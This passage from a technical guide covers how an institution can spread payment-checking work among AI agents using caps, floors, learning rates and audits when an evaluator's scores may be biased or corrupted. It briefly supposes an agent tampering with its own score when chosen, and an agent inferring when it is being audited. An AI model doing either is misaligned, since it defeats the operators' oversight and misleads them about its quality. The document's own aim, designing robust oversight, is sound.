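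A cap can also limit a large loss. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, such as missing a new kind of fraud, that would cost the bank $10 million if that agent handled every payment. A cap doesn't change the expected loss, because the work it takes from one agent goes to another that is just as likely to be faulty. But if only the leading agent has the fault, an 80% cap limits the loss to $8 million, compared with $9.5 million under a 95% cap. That is valuable if the bank could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one. The cap gives no protection if the agents share the fault, which is plausible if they are built on the same language model. It also gives little protection when a single bad action does all the damage.

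De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz have a different reason for their cap. They treat limiting one agent's authority as a goal in itself and leave the institution to choose the thresholds. This reason applies even with a perfect evaluator, so measurements of accuracy can only show what the institution loses by imposing the limit, not whether it should impose one. An institution worried about power should also count each supplier's total share. If four of seven agents run on one company's model, a 30% cap on each agent would still allow that model to do all the work.

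### How to read a triggered cap

It is tempting to treat a triggered cap as a warning about the agent, but a deserving leader triggers it too.

An evaluator that treats A and B alike, accepting 23.75% of wrong outputs and rejecting 11.25% of correct ones, accepts 75.75% of A's outputs and 66% of B's. The lenient evaluator has the same two acceptance rates with the agents swapped. The cap therefore restrains the system equally under either evaluator, although the leader is now A, the better agent, rather than B.

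Only trusted labels can distinguish the two cases, so a triggered cap is a good reason to audit the leader and its nearest rival rather than automatically block the leader's output.

### Selection rules built for corrupted scores

Researchers who study bandits (systems that learn only from the option they choose) have designed rules that tolerate some false scores. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the usual model and gives click fraud and fake reviews as examples. An adversary can change the scores, but a corruption budget C limits the total change over the run. Each round adds the largest change made to any option's score to that total. If scores are 0 or 1, reversing one verdict uses one unit of C.

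An adversary with a small budget can make standard rules fail because these rules choose an agent early. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all agents in turn, keeps a confidence interval for each one's average score, and permanently drops an agent once its interval lies entirely below another's. With two agents, 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, each interval extends about 3.69/√n on either side of the average after n trials. If an adversary turns all of A's early scores into zeros and B averages about 0.65, the rule drops A after about 129 trials of each agent. The attack reverses only about 103 verdicts, but the system then uses B for the remaining 9,740 or so rounds and loses about 1,460 correct outputs.

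Rules that never drop an option permanently can be vulnerable too. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, describe an attack that replaces every score with zero unless the system chose the attacker's favourite. An efficient rule soon tries options that seem worthless only rarely, so the attacker seldom has to interfere, and the expected number of false scores grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) similarly reports that, for a popular family of rules that choose the option with the highest plausible value, an adversary can make losses grow in proportion to T once corruption exceeds the order of log T.

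Lykouris and colleagues protect the elimination rule in two ways. If C is known, they widen each interval by C/n on both sides. In the example, that adds 0.8 after 129 trials, so A stays in use. If C is unknown, they run several copies of the rule and choose copy number ℓ with probability of about 1/2^ℓ. The seventh copy runs in about one round in 128, so if 100 verdicts are corrupted, it receives fewer than one of them on average. When a slower copy drops an option, all faster copies drop it too. This protection requires long runs, because over 10,000 rounds the seventh copy would run only about 78 times, which is too few to tell A from B.

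BARBAR, the algorithm in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019), never permanently drops an option. It runs in epochs, each longer than the last. At the end of each epoch, it uses only that epoch's scores to estimate how far every option is behind the best one, so the effect of a false score fades. In the next epoch, it gives each option trials in inverse proportion to the square of that gap. In the fourth epoch, for example, an option that seems 50 points behind gets a sixteenth as many trials as the leader.

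With its published constants, BARBAR is also slow to start. For two agents, 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, its first epoch would last about 17,000 rounds, with both agents equally likely to be chosen throughout. The run would end before the algorithm had learned anything. A designer would have to reduce the constants and check by simulation that the protection still holds.

Two papers from 2025 improve on these results. In BARBAR, an adversary can lengthen an epoch by making the options look similar, which causes more trials of bad ones. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes epoch lengths in advance and gives the spare trials to the option that appears best.

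*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) analyses SAMBA, a relative of the plain update that adjusts the selection probabilities directly. SAMBA stores only its current probabilities, so a false score shifts them once and later uncorrupted scores can undo the shift. The paper's simulation ran for 100,000 rounds with ten options and a corruption budget of 3,000, applied in the middle of the run. SAMBA lost about 1,055 units of reward, compared with 3,323 to 6,285 for four other algorithms. Its guarantee requires a learning rate below gap / (best mean reward − gap). For A and B with a perfect evaluator, that limit is 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23.

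The table compares how fast corruption increases regret. K is the number of options. The last column omits constants and logarithms, so it is only a guide to relative size.

| Source | Growth of the extra regret | With C = 100, seven agents and gaps of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | K × C / gap, added up over the worse options | 28,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | K × C | 700 |
| Liu and colleagues | C / gap | 667 |
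| Hu and Chen | C | 100 |

No rule can do better than growth in proportion to C, at least if it also performs well on honest scores.

All four results assume that the adversary commits to the false scores before the system draws an option. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) studies the harder case in which the adversary sees the system's choice before changing the scores. An agent that can tamper with its own score fits this case because it needs to act only in rounds when the system has chosen it. For K unrelated options, regret must then grow at least in proportion to K × C, so Hu and Chen's improvement does not apply.

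Di and Gu also identify a danger in very low floors. Many bandit rules divide an agent's score by its chance of selection, to compensate for how rarely it is chosen. If that chance is 1%, the score from a false acceptance is multiplied by 100. A 5% floor limits the multiplier to 20. The plain update avoids this problem because it does not divide by the chance of selection.

### When the evaluator's errors never stop

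A corruption budget suits a fault that ends, such as a broken test server or an answer key that was wrong for one afternoon. It does not suit a lasting bias. The lenient evaluator is wrong on 17% to 18% of verdicts whichever agent is working, which comes to more than 1,700 wrong verdicts in 10,000 rounds. A system that always chose B would lose only 1,500 correct outputs. A guarantee that losses stay in proportion to C is therefore worthless here. (Random errors at equal rates don't need a corruption budget, because they leave the ranking intact.)

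Rangi and colleagues show that audits can replace the missing guarantee. In one of their methods, the system obtains a trusted score for every trial until it has identified the best option, then uses that option and ignores further scores. The number of trusted scores grows only with log T, and no attack on the ordinary scores can affect the result. If the system audits 240 outputs from each of agents A and B and chooses the agent that was right more often, it picks the worse one about once in 10,000 attempts. The guarantee holds only if the auditors are right and the agents stay the same, so the system has to repeat the audits after an agent is updated.

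Rangi and colleagues prove that if the number of audits is limited to M and the attacker has no limit, the worst-case loss is at least proportional to T × √(K/M). Halving this minimum takes four times as many audits.

Some recent work tries to use audits more efficiently. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* combines a biased judge's scores with audits, and audits more often where the judge's error is most uncertain. It still gives every output some minimum chance of an audit, because the correction could otherwise be biased. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (2026) looks for the kinds of request where trusted checks best distinguish the candidates. For systems with several evaluators, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) models biases that depend on both the task and the chosen option, and adds random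 audits to learn the truth.

### Sharing work when quality is uncertain

Goldberg and colleagues offer a more precise use of randomness than a fixed cap. They study research funders, some of which already use lotteries to choose between proposals of similar merit. Their method, MERIT, starts from a range of plausible quality for each proposal. If one range lies entirely above another, the first proposal is better. If two ranges overlap, either could be better, and the funder has no probabilities to say which is more likely. MERIT then chooses the lottery that maximises

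the smallest expected number of truly best proposals selected, over all rankings that fit the ranges

A system that picks one agent per task can limit how far it favours one agent by splitting the tasks equally among all agents that no other agent clearly beats. The rest get no tasks.

Suppose auditors check 40 outputs from each agent and find A right on 32 and B on 26. The 95% Wilson intervals are 65% to 90% for A and 50% to 78% for B. They overlap, so each agent gets half of the work. If the proportions stay the same with 200 outputs each, the intervals become 74% to 85% and 58% to 71%. They no longer overlap, so A gets all of the work. Splitting the work after 40 outputs is cautious, since A is probably the better agent and an operator who cares only about expected accuracy should already prefer it.

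In simulations with a known model of reviewers' errors, MERIT selected about as many of the best proposals as deterministic selection did. In the worst case over all plausible rankings, its success rate was up to 0.19 higher than that of the Swiss National Science Foundation's lottery. MERIT also used little randomness on the foundation's 2020 grant data, putting only 3.4% of proposals into a lottery when the ranges came from the foundation's own model.

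The ranges have to allow for bias as well as chance. After 500 trials of each agent, the lenient evaluator's acceptance rates give ranges of 72% to 79% for B and 62% to 70% for A, so MERIT would give all the work to B, the worse agent. Goldberg and colleagues suggest widening the ranges when earlier experiments show how large a bias can be. If leniency might reach 20 percentage points, the widened ranges overlap and the agents share the work.

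MERIT also gives no work to an agent that looks clearly worse, so the system gets no new evidence about that agent. When the system picks only one agent, a tiny change in a range can move an agent's share from 50% to zero. Goldberg and colleagues prove a form of stability, but their result does not cover choosing a single option.

### Setting the cap, the floor, the learning rate and the audit rate together

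These four settings depend on one another. The audits are the best place to start because they determine how soon anyone can discover that the wrong agent is leading. The figures below continue the example of the bank with 7,000 payments a week.

1. **Choose the smallest difference worth finding.** To tell 80% from 65%, auditors need about 135 trusted labels per agent. To tell 80% from 75%, they need about 1,090. If the labels cost more than the difference is worth, accept that the system may use the slightly worse agent.

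2. **Set the audit rate.** Decide how soon the answer has to arrive. For two agents and a weekly answer, the bank needs 270 labels a week, or 3.9% of payments. Divide them equally between the agents and choose the outputs at random.

3. **Set the floor to supply those outputs.** Divide the labels needed per agent by the number of tasks in the period. Here 135/7,000 is 1.9%, so a floor of 2% is enough. With only 500 payments a week, the floor would have to be 27%, and it would be better to run the trailing agent on extra tasks in the background. An agent with a small share may be able to infer that auditors check nearly everything it does, so audit it again once its share has grown.

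4. **Set the cap from the losses and the power the institution will accept.** The 2% floor already limits the leader to 98% with two agents and 88% with seven. Go lower only if the largest credible loss would be unaffordable or if the institution wants to limit one agent's or supplier's authority. An 80% cap would cost the bank 2.7 points of accuracy whenever A deserves its lead, compared with using the floor alone.

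5. **Set the learning rate so that the audit arrives before the system has moved too far.** Let s be the largest share an agent may reach before its first audit, and let x = s/(1 − s). Let N be the number of tasks until the results arrive, and let g be the largest plausible difference between the two agents' mean rewards. For two agents that start at even chances, the average path of the plain update requires

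 learning rate ≤ (ln x + (x − 1/x)/2) / (g × N)

With scores of +1 and −1, the lenient evaluator's acceptance rates give g = 0.195. If s is 75% and N is 7,000, the highest rate is about 0.0018. At the Santander experiment's rate of 0.05, B would have 95% of the work in just over a day. But a rate of 0.0018 also delays a deserving agent, since even with a perfect evaluator A would need about 23,000 payments to reach 95%. If labels take three more weeks to arrive, N rises to 28,000 and the highest rate falls to about 0.00045.

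6. **Simulate the whole system.** Use each agent's audited accuracy and the evaluator's error rates for that agent, including the ends of their intervals. Run the simulation many times and count how often the wrong agent leads when the audit arrives, since individual runs can stray far from the average path. With more than two agents, use the simulation instead of the formula in step 5.

7. **Decide in advance what an audit result will change.** If the audited ranking contradicts the scores, move the work to the better agent and stop learning from the evaluator until someone has repaired it. If the audit finds no clear difference, keep the current shares and continue collecting labels. If an agent, the evaluator or the mix of tasks changes, repeat the calculation from step 1.
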